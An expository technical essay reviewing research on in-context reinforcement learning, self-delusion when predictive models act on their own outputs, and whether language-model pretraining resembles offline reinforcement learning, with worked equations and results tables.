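Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) use this in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many related tasks, save every episode in the order it happened, and train a transformer to predict the next action from a long stretch of this history. The loss is the usual one for sequence prediction:

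$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(a_t \mid o_1,a_1,r_1,\dots,o_{t-1},a_{t-1},r_{t-1},o_t\big)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$. Unlike the Decision Transformer, the model gets no target return, and its context covers several episodes instead of part of one.

Suppose each recorded task is a repeated choice between two slot machines. One pays more often, but which one varies from task to task. The recorded learner tries both and gradually settles on the better one. To predict its fiftieth choice, the transformer has to use the rewards earlier in the record, because memorising "left" or "right" won't work across tasks. If someone then lets the transformer choose between two new machines and adds each choice and reward to its context, it will also try both and settle on the better one. Its weights never change, so all of the learning happens in the context. Researchers call this in-context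 reinforcement learning.

Such a model can do much better than the average behaviour in its data, most of which may come from early training, when the agents were unskilled. It can also succeed on tasks that no recorded agent faced. But a model that imitated the original algorithm perfectly would learn the same way and stop improving at the same level. A model can reach that level sooner if its training data skip some episodes, because it then learns to improve more from one episode to the next.

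The method works only if the episodes are in order and the context is long enough to show the agent improving. Shuffled episodes would contain the same actions and rewards but no progress to predict. Laskin and colleagues compared their method with a transformer trained only on expert play, which did not learn to improve on new tasks, presumably because an expert's record doesn't show how the expert learned what works.

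The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which Lee, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), works differently. It doesn't need the record of a learner. Each training example consists of some interactions with a task, a state from the same task and the best action in that state, which the model has to predict. Since the interactions $D$ usually leave some doubt about which task $m$ they came from, the ideal prediction is

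$$P(a\mid s,D)=\sum_m P(m\mid D)\;\mathbf 1\big[a=\pi^*_m(s)\big]$$

where $\pi^*_m$ is the best policy for task $m$. If the evidence makes it 80% likely that the left machine is better, the model chooses left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. This is posterior sampling, a well-established way to balance trying things out against using what one knows. As evidence accumulates, the model settles on the better machine. The difficulty is that someone has to know the best actions for the training tasks, so another method has to solve those tasks first.

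In both cases the ability to learn from reward comes from outside the predictor. Algorithm Distillation copies it from a reinforcement learning algorithm, which may itself use dynamic programming, while the Decision-Pretrained Transformer gets it from correct answers on a wide range of tasks.

General-purpose language models had no such purpose-built training, and the evidence on whether they learn from reward in context is mixed. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, described slot-machine problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in the prompt. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a summary of past results that the researchers had computed. With the raw history, models often stopped trying options whose value was still uncertain. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs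 are Greedy Agents*, found a similar weakness in the small Gemma 2 models, which tended to settle early on whichever option had done best so far, even when their written reasoning described a better strategy. All of these models are old, so current ones may not share these failures.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) report a more positive result in *Reward Is Enough*. After each attempt at a task, they add the model's answer and a numerical reward to the prompt and ask the model to try again. Its answers improve over repeated attempts on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments, without any change to the weights.

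A model could improve over rounds without learning from the reward, because each round also gives it another attempt and more earlier answers to avoid or build on. The cleanest test would keep the same answers in the prompt but shuffle their rewards, which should make the model do worse if it learns from reward but not if it only benefits from repeated attempts. Most of the models in these studies had also been through post-training, so even a clear success wouldn't show that next-token prediction on ordinary text had taught them to learn from reward.

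## What goes wrong when a predictor acts on its own predictions?

During training, every action in a model's context came from somebody else, such as a player, a driver or the writer of a document. Once the model starts to act, its context also includes its own actions, which it processes the same way as the recorded ones. This can mislead even a model that predicts its training data perfectly.

### Observing an action and taking one

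*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an expert stock trader who can tell, perhaps from private information, whether a share is about to rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. The records show the trades and their results but not the private information. In every recorded trajectory, the expert therefore makes a profit, whether by buying or by selling.

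If rises and falls are equally common, a model trained on these records gives buying and selling a probability of one half each. After either action, it predicts a profit with certainty. This is correct for the expert, whose purchase is evidence that the price will rise. But if the model samples "buy" from its own prediction, the purchase isn't evidence of a rise, because the model had no information about the price. The model will therefore lose money half of the time, even though it always predicts a profit.

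With θ for the hidden direction of the price, the two cases are

$$P(\text{profit}\mid \text{buy})=\sum_\theta P(\text{profit}\mid\theta,\text{buy})\,P(\theta\mid\text{buy})=1$$

$$P(\text{profit}\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{buy}))=\sum_\theta P(\text{profit}\mid\theta,\text{buy})\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

The "do" comes from causal inference and marks an action that someone sets without regard to its usual causes. Observing an action changes the probabilities of both its causes and its effects, whereas taking it changes only those of its effects. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls confusing the two an auto-suggestive delusion. The delusion can arise only when a hidden fact, here θ, influenced both the recorded action and the outcome. If the context included θ, both formulas would give the same answer.

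The trading model's mistake is different from the one *You Can't Count on Luck* describes, which is crediting an action for a lucky result. That mistake arises when the user asks for a return that depended on chance, while the trading model goes wrong without anyone asking for a return. Ortega and colleagues add that asking for an outcome can also cause a delusion. The user chose the outcome and did not observe it, so conditioning on it gives the model false information about the hidden fact.

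Over many steps the error can feed on itself. Ortega and colleagues imagine five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert knows which is best, but plays it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. Its probabilities for which machine is best should follow the lower of these two rules, but ordinary conditioning follows the upper one:

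$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The missing reward $o$ divides the odds of machine 3 against any other machine by three. But under ordinary conditioning the choice $a$ multiplies them by six, because the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 when it is the best machine as when it isn't. The odds therefore double, and the probability that machine 3 is best rises from 20% to 33% after a failure, when it should fall to about 8%.

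With ordinary conditioning, the model found the best machine in only one of three simulated runs of 20 plays. In another run it played the same bad machine 19 times and won five times, and in the remaining run it mostly played a different bad machine. With the corrected rule, it ended up on the best machine in all three runs. Three runs are very few, but the arithmetic shows why the model gets stuck.

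The corrected rule amounts to posterior sampling, which the Decision-Pretrained Transformer also learns. Algorithm Distillation also avoids the delusion if its context is long enough, because the recorded learner had no information about the machines beyond its own past choices and rewards, which are all in the context.

### Guesses that turn into facts

Douglas and colleagues describe how this could happen in text. Someone asks a language model about a research paper, and the model, which is uncertain who wrote it, samples the name "Maxwell". The context now contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. In the training text, people who wrote such statements usually knew who the author was, so the statements were good evidence. The model therefore continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

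Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos, and the assistant accepts the correction. When the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers, because it treats its own earlier statements as evidence alongside the customer's.

Suppose that the user writes $x_1$, the model writes $x_2$ and the user replies with $x_3$. The correct inference about a hidden fact is

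$$P(\theta\mid x_1,\mathrm{do}(x_2),x_3)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(x_1\mid\theta)\,P(x_3\mid\theta,x_1,x_2)$$

The model's words still matter for interpreting the reply, but they don't count as evidence about $\theta$ in their own right, because the factor $P(x_2\mid\theta,x_1)$ is left out. An ordinary language model has no direct way to leave out this factor. It learns one prediction for each context, but the same word would have to count differently depending on who wrote it.

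The size of the error depends on what else the context contains. If the prompt includes the paper's title page, a guess about the author is unlikely to mislead the model much. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the observations largely determine the hidden fact, and large when they are ambiguous and the model can't collect more observations.

### Why more records don't help

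One remedy, which Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, requires an expert during training. The model predicts the expert's action, then samples and carries out its own. The expert then shows what the right action would have been, and the loss is the negative log-probability the model assigned to that action. The episode continues from the model's action, so the model learns to predict good actions in contexts where its own earlier choices give no evidence about the right action.

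If the model sells where the recorded expert bought, a fixed record can't show what the same expert would have done next. Another trajectory that begins with a sale can't show this either, because the hidden fact was probably different in that one. The problem would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence of events. Ortega and colleagues leave it unsolved, but suggest that a solution needs assumptions about what the hidden facts could be. Value-based methods have no advantage here, since Q-learning on the trader's records would also learn that buying is always profitable.

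Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the model on its own actions and their real outcomes, which doesn't require an expert. Half of the trading model's purchases lose money, so a model retrained on them learns that buying is profitable half of the time. This requires that the hidden fact vary independently of what the model does and that someone observe the outcomes. Retraining without outcomes makes matters worse. Ortega and colleagues note that if a model's guesses about authors are added to the next training corpus, learning from that corpus only confirms the guesses.

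Douglas and colleagues tested the remedy on a padlock with 15 switches, which a player flips one at a time until they match a secret code. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five vary. The recorded experts know the whole code, so they never need to flip a switch twice. A small transformer trained on their games can learn the ten fixed settings but cannot know the other five.

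In a smaller version, three switches start off, and their correct settings are unknown. An expert who has flipped all three must have opened the lock. When the model flips all three one at a time, it has tried only four of the eight combinations, yet it predicts with near certainty that the lock is open.

| Model | Delusion measure | Success at finding the code |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
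| Then retrained on its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random games | – | 0.05% |

The delusion measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predicted probability that the lock will open and the true probability. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and a model that is certain of an event with a true chance of one in four scores 1.386. Retraining reduced the measure to about an eighth of its previous value but hardly improved success, because a more accurate prediction doesn't reveal the code. The expert records were still useful, since a model that learned from random games almost never opened the lock.

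### Expecting someone else to make the next move

A model can also choose badly when the recorded agents had no private information. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and explain it with a card game. The player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A game that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and all other games lose.

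Suppose the data come from players who choose at random. Half start with a diamond, and a quarter of these go on to play two more, so 1/8 of all games start with a diamond and win. The other half start with a heart and win half of the time, which makes 1/4 of all games. Then

$$P(\text{diamond first}\mid\text{win})=\frac{1/8}{1/8+1/4}=\frac13$$

A model conditioned on winning starts with a heart two thirds of the time. If it starts with a diamond, it always plays two more, because nobody in the data won any other way after that start. A first diamond would therefore guarantee the model a win. But conditioning weights the first card by how often random players won after playing it, which for a diamond was only a quarter of the time. The model therefore chooses its first card as if a random player will choose the rest.

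The hidden variable here is the policy that produced the game. Adding some good players to the data doesn't necessarily help. If a tenth of the players always chose diamonds and the rest played at random, a first diamond would still lead to a win only 39% of the time, and the model would start with a heart slightly more than half the time.

Now suppose we record many games by the conditioned model, train a new model on them and condition on winning again. In the new data, a first diamond wins every time and a first heart half of the time. Conditioning multiplies the odds of a diamond by the ratio of these success rates, which is two, and it does so again in each further round:

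| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Conditioned once | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Conditioned twice | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Conditioned three times | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Conditioned four times | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The first round makes the opening worse but corrects the later cards, and the opening can improve only after that. Dynamic programming also works backwards from the end of the game, but it would find the best opening from the random games alone. Incoherence is therefore a limitation of conditioning on success, while the trader's delusion comes from information missing from the record.

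Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated conditioning converges to an optimal policy under these assumptions:

- The task has a fixed starting state, finitely many states and actions, and a fixed number of steps.
- The only reward is a success or failure at the end, with a probability that depends on the last state and action.
- The original policy gives every action in every state some probability.
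- Each round conditions exactly, which in practice means unlimited fresh games and a perfect fit.

For a single decision, the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,P(\text{success}\mid a)^k$$

The predictor always comes to choose the better action almost every time, but this can take many rounds. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and start out equally likely, the better one reaches a probability of 99% only after about 230 rounds.

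The proof also implies that incoherence goes to zero in the limit. Douglas and colleagues measure incoherence as the KL divergence between the policy conditioned on success and the policy itself, summed over all states, so it is zero when conditioning on success no longer changes the policy.

An experiment with tic-tac-toe tested this. A small transformer was trained on all 255,168 possible games, then played to win against an opponent that moved at random. It then had two more rounds of training, each on 10,000 recorded games of its own. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

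| Model conditioned on winning | Score going first | Divergence going first | Score going second | Divergence going second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 4.48 | 0.62 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 4.63 | 0.68 | 5.68 |

The scores rose, even when the model went second, which it never did in the retraining games. Measured incoherence fell and then rose. The theorem only describes the limit, so incoherence can rise along the way. Even in the exact card game, the divergence for the first card rises slightly, from 0.057 to 0.059, before it starts to fall.

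The experiment is weaker evidence that reduced incoherence caused the improvement, because retraining also taught the model how often the random opponent makes each move, which could account for some of the gain. The original dataset contains every possible game once, but in actual play the opponent makes the two replies in a particular five-move game with probability 1/48 and the four replies in a particular nine-move game with probability 1/384.

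### Do language models make these mistakes?

The padlock result shows that the delusion can occur in a trained transformer as well as in an idealised predictor. It doesn't show how serious the problem is in a large language model, because the game is designed to hide part of the code and has few other clues. Douglas and colleagues suggest tests on full-scale language models as a next step. Researchers have since measured several related effects, but none of their experiments isolates either error.

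In the closest counterpart to the slot machines, Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models histories of random play in which the last action was repeated up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time regardless of its reward, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. Reinforcement learning on its own reasoning cut the small model's rate from 70% to 35% for histories with up to ten repetitions, but the rate stayed high for longer histories. Schmied and colleagues suspect that supervised pretraining causes the habit. The results fit the delusion, in which repeating an action makes it look better, but a simple tendency to copy would produce the same numbers.

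Retraining can also introduce problems. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained on expert slot-machine play, or with reinforcement learning, did better overall than models without this training but were more likely to stop exploring too early.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's past mistakes affect its later answers. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. To separate the effect of mistakes from that of a long context, they rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. They scored each update to the total separately, so an earlier wrong total did not automatically make later answers wrong.

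The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but errors still made them worse. The model's ability was the same in every condition, so the drop looks like an inference about the author. In ordinary text, a writer who has made many mistakes is probably careless and will probably make more. This resembles incoherence, where the hidden variable is also the policy behind the actions, but it could equally be imitation of the examples in the context. The difficulty of each step also seems to matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that a written counter, which only goes up by one at each step, stayed accurate on the same family of models where the running total failed.

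Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation, or that reasoning afresh at each turn may make the earlier answers matter less. The models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and deleting the history also helped models that don't reason. Both observations favour the second explanation, in which the models need not recognise the wrong answers as their own to avoid being misled by them.

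Text within the reasoning can still redirect a model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a grid task in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning and added a claim that a second look at the grid had shown a different move to be correct. The model switched to that move every time if its original choice had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. Neutral sentences did not have this effect. The model acted as if the second look had really happened. But a model has to rely on its earlier reasoning to reason at all, so some of this sensitivity is useful.

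### Can a model tell that it wrote the earlier text?

A long context might limit the damage by revealing who took the earlier actions. Suppose that 90% of the recorded traders are experts who always profit, and the other 10% guess and profit half the time. After its first purchase, the model predicts a 95% chance of profit. One loss shows that this trader is guessing, and the prediction drops to the correct 50%. The delusion then ends, provided that the data include people who guess and the context includes the results. A model that guesses a paper's author usually gets no such feedback.

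The text alone may also reveal that a model wrote it, because real models make errors that accumulate, and lower sampling temperatures make text unusually predictable. A perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 could not be detected this way, since its text would have exactly the same distribution as the training text.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for signs that models use such clues. They had five post-trained models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured how uncertain each model was about the next token while reading all five models' answers. Each model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The difference was essentially absent in models with around 2 billion parameters and largest in those with around 70 billion.

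The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference. The difference was also essentially absent in the base version of OLMo 3, whose developers published its intermediate versions. It first appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Later training on preferences and rewards extended it to other text. These results suggest that post-trained models recognise their own writing to some degree, but give little evidence that base models do.

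Recognizing its own text would end the delusion only if the model also stopped treating its guesses as evidence. Lower uncertainty doesn't show that it has stopped, and could mean that it commits more firmly to what it has already written. A separate test by G. and Lindsey is more encouraging. They sometimes wrote the first few words of Llama 3.1 70B's answer, on a topic the model had not chosen, and it could often report the interference when asked. They did not test tasks in which a model's own text alternates with tool results and documents, where telling its own text from the rest would matter most.

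## Does pretraining on ordinary text amount to offline reinforcement learning?

Pretraining meets half of the definition of offline reinforcement learning, because a base model learns from a fixed record of what people wrote and tries nothing out itself. The other half is learning a policy that earns high reward, and writers disagree about whether pretraining does this. Some think text contains enough signs of skill and success for a prompt to serve as a target return. Others think a model trained this way only imitates people, however skilled they are.

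### Text as the work of people with goals

People usually write for a purpose, such as answering a question, winning an argument or fixing a program. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that to predict such text well, a model has to infer something about the writer's beliefs and goals. If $z$ stands for these traits and $c$ for the text so far, the prediction for the next piece of text $x$ is

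$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_z P(z\mid c)\;p(x\mid z,c)$$

A prompt changes $P(z\mid c)$, so the same network can continue a text as a physicist or a conspiracy theorist would, depending on which the context suggests.

Andreas tested this with a toy encyclopedia. Each article was a list of ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, including statements that contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. After five statements, a linear readout of the network's internal state identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for one kind of author, 89% of its output was consistent with that kind of author.

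Andreas describes a real example that is closer to a return token. Other researchers had trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of its neurons still predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at a high value made the network write favourable reviews, and fixing it at a low value made it write hostile ones. The network had learned something like a score, but the score measured the reviewer's opinion of the product, not the quality of the review.

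The forum post *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* presents the Decision Transformer as a method for turning a language model into an agent. The method supplies the rewards, so it can't show that a base model is already such an agent. But rewards in ordinary text wouldn't have to be numbers, because a word of thanks or a teacher's comment can also show that something went well.

A related view treats the network as a simulator of the characters in its text. The network can write both sides of an argument, so it doesn't share the goal of either. Better prediction doesn't make its characters more competent, because a good simulator also imitates incompetent people well. On this view, a base model isn't an agent that seeks reward, but the right prompt can make it simulate one.

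A middle position is that pretraining makes a model somewhat goal-directed, because predicting people who pursue goals requires reproducing some of how they pursue them. But likelihood training favours covering everything people might do, including mistakes, so it should make a model less goal-directed than repeatedly reinforcing the model's own successful outputs would.

### What the objective leaves out

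Levine objects that a language model models people or, most literally, the keys they press at a computer. Predicting what someone would have typed isn't the same as completing the task they were working on.

Suppose the answer to a physics problem depends on a single minus sign in a solution of several hundred tokens. Next-token training treats the sign as one token among many, so getting it wrong adds no more to the loss than missing an equally unexpected synonym. A reward for correct answers would depend on the sign but not on the synonym. Levine compares the model to an architect too busy making the columns look authentically Greco-Roman to worry about whether the building will stand.

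Agents trained on the same data can also learn different behavior if their rewards differ. In one of Levine's examples, three agents learn from the same recorded conversations, in which one speaker asks questions to work out which picture the other has in mind. The first agent is rewarded for questions that lead to the right picture. The second is also penalized for questions answered with yes or no, and the third for any question that gets an uninformative answer. Each reward calls for a different way of asking questions. Next-token training on the same conversations has only one solution, to ask what the recorded speakers asked, as often as they asked it.

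Levine's main example is a tech support desk. One expert puts angry customers in a good mood but can't answer their technical questions, while another has the technical skill but less charm. A method that estimates values could learn that customers in a good mood stay patient, and that patient customers get through long repairs. It could then combine the friendly opening with the skilled repair, even if nobody in the data had done both.

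A language model might instead infer from a friendly opening which expert is speaking, and the better it does this, the more its technical answers will resemble those of the expert who can't fix the computer. The inference about writers that Andreas describes would then hinder stitching, just as access to the history hurt the Decision Transformer on the stitching tests. This is a prediction from the theory, and a model trained on very varied text may generalise better than this.

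Levine concludes that reinforcement learning should be built on top of the language model. The pretrained model would supply knowledge of how people behave, including concepts such as a customer's mood, and the rewards would define its purpose. When Levine wrote, it was still unclear how much task data this saves.

Levine is plainly right about the training objective, and Andreas doesn't claim otherwise. Andreas denies that the encyclopedia network as a whole is an agent with something to communicate, since its articles don't even reflect one consistent set of beliefs. So pretraining is not offline reinforcement learning in the strict sense. It could still produce, as a by-product, a model that a user can condition on success, but whether it does is an empirical question.

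### Asking for skill is not asking for success

Suppose that a fifth of the people who answer a certain kind of question online are experts, who are right 90% of the time, and that everyone else is right half of the time. A model that imitates this mixture is right 58% of the time. Now suppose that three quarters of those who introduce themselves as experts really are. A prompt that opens with "I am an expert" raises the model's accuracy to

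$$0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.5=0.8$$

A more convincing prompt could raise it to 90%, but no further, because the model would still imitate the experts' mistakes. If every recorded answer were labeled correct or incorrect, a perfectly trained model asked for a correct answer would always give one, at least for questions in the data.

A prompt selects a kind of writer, rather than a result as a return does. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, an essay on agents built by conditioning on high reward, predicts that even when the data contain rewards, such an agent should perform like the best people in its data and not much better. (A model can outperform those people by averaging out their different mistakes, as the chess experiment showed, but that doesn't depend on a reward.) The essay describes this limit as partly a safety advantage, because an agent that stays close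 to human behaviour is less likely to find harmful ways of earning reward that no person has tried.

The best-known test of prompting a model to answer skillfully used TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas reports that models given a neutral prompt were right about 38% of the time, and that larger models did worse than small ones. Accuracy rose to 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither of these two prompts contained information about the test questions.

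This result supports both sides. The larger models did poorly, as Levine's argument implies they would, since a better predictor of internet text repeats its popular errors more faithfully. But the 20-point gain means that the models could often distinguish the true answer from the popular one and gave the true one when the context called for it. The successful prompt also stated that the writer wanted to give truthful answers and included truthful examples, so the gain can't be attributed to the claim of expertise alone.

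These figures are from 2022 and don't establish that asking for expertise raises accuracy in current models. Developers now train models to answer carefully by default, so such a prompt may add little. Any gain could also come from post-training.

### Do documents contain usable outcomes?

Some documents record how things turned out. Forum answers have votes, code repositories have test results, and chess transcripts list who won. A model can use such an outcome as a Decision Transformer uses its return only if three conditions hold.

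One is that the outcome must come before the text it describes. A language model reads from left to right, so if a verdict comes at the end, the model never has it as input when it predicts what came before. It learns to predict the verdict from the text, which is judging and not writing. The two are related by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{text}\mid\text{good})\;\propto\;p(\text{text})\;P(\text{good}\mid\text{text})$$

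A user could therefore generate many texts and keep the ones that the model predicts will be followed by a good verdict. This takes more computation than putting a token in the prompt, and it adds a selection step that pretraining doesn't include.

The outcome must also measure success at the task. Votes measure popularity, which depends partly on timing, so asking for a highly rated answer can reintroduce the problem of conditioning on luck. Finally, most documents don't include an outcome, and the model can learn how outcomes relate to the text only if they are common enough and consistent enough in form.

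Researchers can avoid all three difficulties by adding the labels themselves. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2-sized models (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated every sentence, or every line of code, and they put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it based on its score. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" marker. They compare this method with the Decision Transformer.

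They tested it on three problems: offensive text, leaked personal information and badly formatted Python code. For offensive text, the average toxicity score of the generated text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Labelling each sentence worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. A sentence-level marker is more like an immediate reward than a return-to-go, because it rates only the sentence that follows it and not the text after that sentence.

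Korbak and colleagues also tried using the same scores to filter out low-scoring documents. This was a strong competitor, as cloning the best trajectories was on the robot tasks. But for personal information and code, filtering moved the model's output furthest from that of GPT-3, a much more capable model, and they took this as a sign of lost ability. Two established offline reinforcement learning methods barely improved on the scores of ordinary pretraining and made the models considerably less capable. Both weight the training text by an exponential of its reward, and one first subtracts a learned value estimate from the reward.

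Models that had the markers throughout training had a lower score for leaked personal information (0.0013) than models that got feedback only in the second half (0.0018). When Korbak and colleagues searched for prompts that would provoke leaks, the fully labelled model took ten rounds to reach the level of leakage that a model with late feedback reached after one. With every training method, the search kept finding prompts that provoked worse leaks.

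This is good evidence that a language model can learn to use a return-like label, but weaker evidence that ordinary text lacks one, because the ordinary model in the main comparison had no prompt. A fairer test of the second claim would have prompted that model for polite text. The same scorers labelled the training data and judged the results, so some of the improvement may reflect quirks of the scorers.

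All three labels also rate the surface of the text rather than whether it achieved anything. Among the code models, those trained with markers did worse than the ordinary model on HumanEval, which checks whether generated programs pass tests. Filtering and the two weighted methods matched or beat the models trained with markers. The label for code rated formatting, so asking for "good" code meant asking for tidy code, which might not work.

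*Introspective X Training* (2026) uses a broader judgement of quality. It rates each document from 1 to 5 and puts the rating before the text in words, from "low" to "high". Another version uses a written critique, which can also explain what is wrong with the document. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the feedback along with the document. In later fine-tuning on conversations, the feedback goes into the system message, which the model takes as input but doesn't learn to predict, much like returns in the original Decision Transformer. According to the paper, this feedback improves scaling at every stage of training.

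Labels can help without measuring quality. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learn faster when trained with metadata, which is information about a document that needn't include any judgement of it. Some of the benefit of a quality label might therefore come from indicating what kind of document follows, rather than from acting as a reward.

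Researchers get better results by adding labels, which suggests that pretraining on ordinary text leaves much of this signal unused. The boundary between pretraining and offline reinforcement learning is therefore not fixed. A base model whose training data includes quality ratings added by its developers has had something close to return-conditioned supervised learning, even though its loss is still next-token prediction.

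### Does learning from text help with control?

If predicting text teaches a model something general about acting, it might help even in tasks without words. Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a network of the Decision Transformer's size on Wikipedia articles, then on records of simulated robots. It averaged 78.3 on the nine D4RL datasets, while a Decision Transformer that started from random weights averaged 74.7. Starting from GPT-2, a larger language model, gave 80.1. Pretraining also made learning faster. On one Walker dataset, the Wikipedia model took 43 minutes and the Decision Transformer took over three hours. Reid and colleagues foresaw a future where everyone uses a pretrained language model for offline reinforcement learning.

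The gains are less certain than they appear because Reid and colleagues used three training runs, stopped training early and copied the Decision Transformer's scores from the original paper. They also added terms to the training loss, including one that pushed the robot inputs closer to the model's representations of words.

A model trained to predict images pixel by pixel scored only 3.7. In *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, Takagi (2022) attributes part of this failure to the image model's very large gradients, which the training procedure cut down to a fixed limit. The low score is therefore weaker evidence that language is special. Takagi also found that the language-trained model learned efficiently even without any context, so its advantage can't depend entirely on better use of the history.

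Shi, Liu and colleagues got larger gains with LaMo, described in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They froze GPT-2's weights and trained added weights amounting to 0.7% of the network. They also used more flexible input and output layers and, in some tasks, kept training the model on Wikipedia text alongside the control task.

| Tasks | LaMo | Decision Transformer | Reid and colleagues' method | CQL |
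|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen and reaching, rare rewards | 47.9 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 10.6 |
| The same with less data | 31.1 | 16.7 | 17.9 | 11.0 |
| Three Atari games | 226.0 | 182.6 | 78.2 | 189.1 |
| Three walking and running robots | 63.3 | 57.9 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| The same robots with less data | 57.4 | 39.4 | 51.4 | 51.3 |

LaMo helped most when data were scarce. Trained on 0.5% of one Walker dataset, it scored 66.9, compared with 16.7 for the Decision Transformer. With all the robot data, it only matched CQL. Starting from a language model does not guarantee improvement. In the same table, Reid and colleagues' method did much worse than the plain Decision Transformer on Atari and on the full kitchen and reaching data. These results again come from three runs each, and the Atari scores vary widely between runs.

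*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested whether the pretraining text needs to be meaningful. It replaced Wikipedia with sequences from a random Markov chain, in which each of 100 symbols has fixed, randomly chosen probabilities for the next symbol. It also tried symbols drawn independently, where the only thing to learn is how often each one occurs. The comparison covers twelve robot datasets with 20 runs each and uses the scores at the end of training rather than the best scores during it.

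| What the network learned to predict first | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Independent random symbols | 71.3 |
| Random Markov chain | 73.6 |

The random sequences did at least as well as Wikipedia, and the Markov chain needed only a quarter as many pretraining steps. Making each symbol depend on several earlier ones, which is more like language, didn't improve the results further. Random data even helped CQL, which uses a different kind of network, raising its average from 78.0 to 84.9. Most of the benefit in these tasks therefore probably comes from moving the weights into a range where they are easy to train, rather than from knowledge shared by text and robot control.

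However, an experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that word order may matter for some control problems. They replaced GPT-2 in LaMo with a model trained on randomly shuffled Wikipedia text. This model was competitive with the Decision Transformer but did worse than the full LaMo on some tasks. They didn't try the Markov chain, so simpler data might have done as well.

Knowledge from text might help far more in tasks where states and actions have names, such as a kitchen described in words, than in tasks where the states are the angles of a robot's joints. But even a large benefit there wouldn't show that pretraining is offline reinforcement learning. In all of these experiments, the network started from pretraining on text and then trained on recorded trajectories, which supplied the rewards.

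## Are a language model's next-token scores already values?

Ordinary text doesn't come with rewards, but some researchers argue that a model trained on it has learned values anyway. Their argument is about logits, the scores a language model gives to every possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that the scores can satisfy a version of the equation behind Q-learning.

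### From whole sequences to single tokens

Suppose a model writes two-letter strings, and we give each string a weight: 8 for AA, 1 for AB, 5 for BA and 5 for BB. A string's probability is its weight divided by the total, 19. If we treat each weight as the exponential of a reward $R$, the general form is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp R(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp R(x,y')}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ a complete response. Researchers call this an energy-based model. It scores whole responses, so AA has a reward of log 8, or about 2.08.

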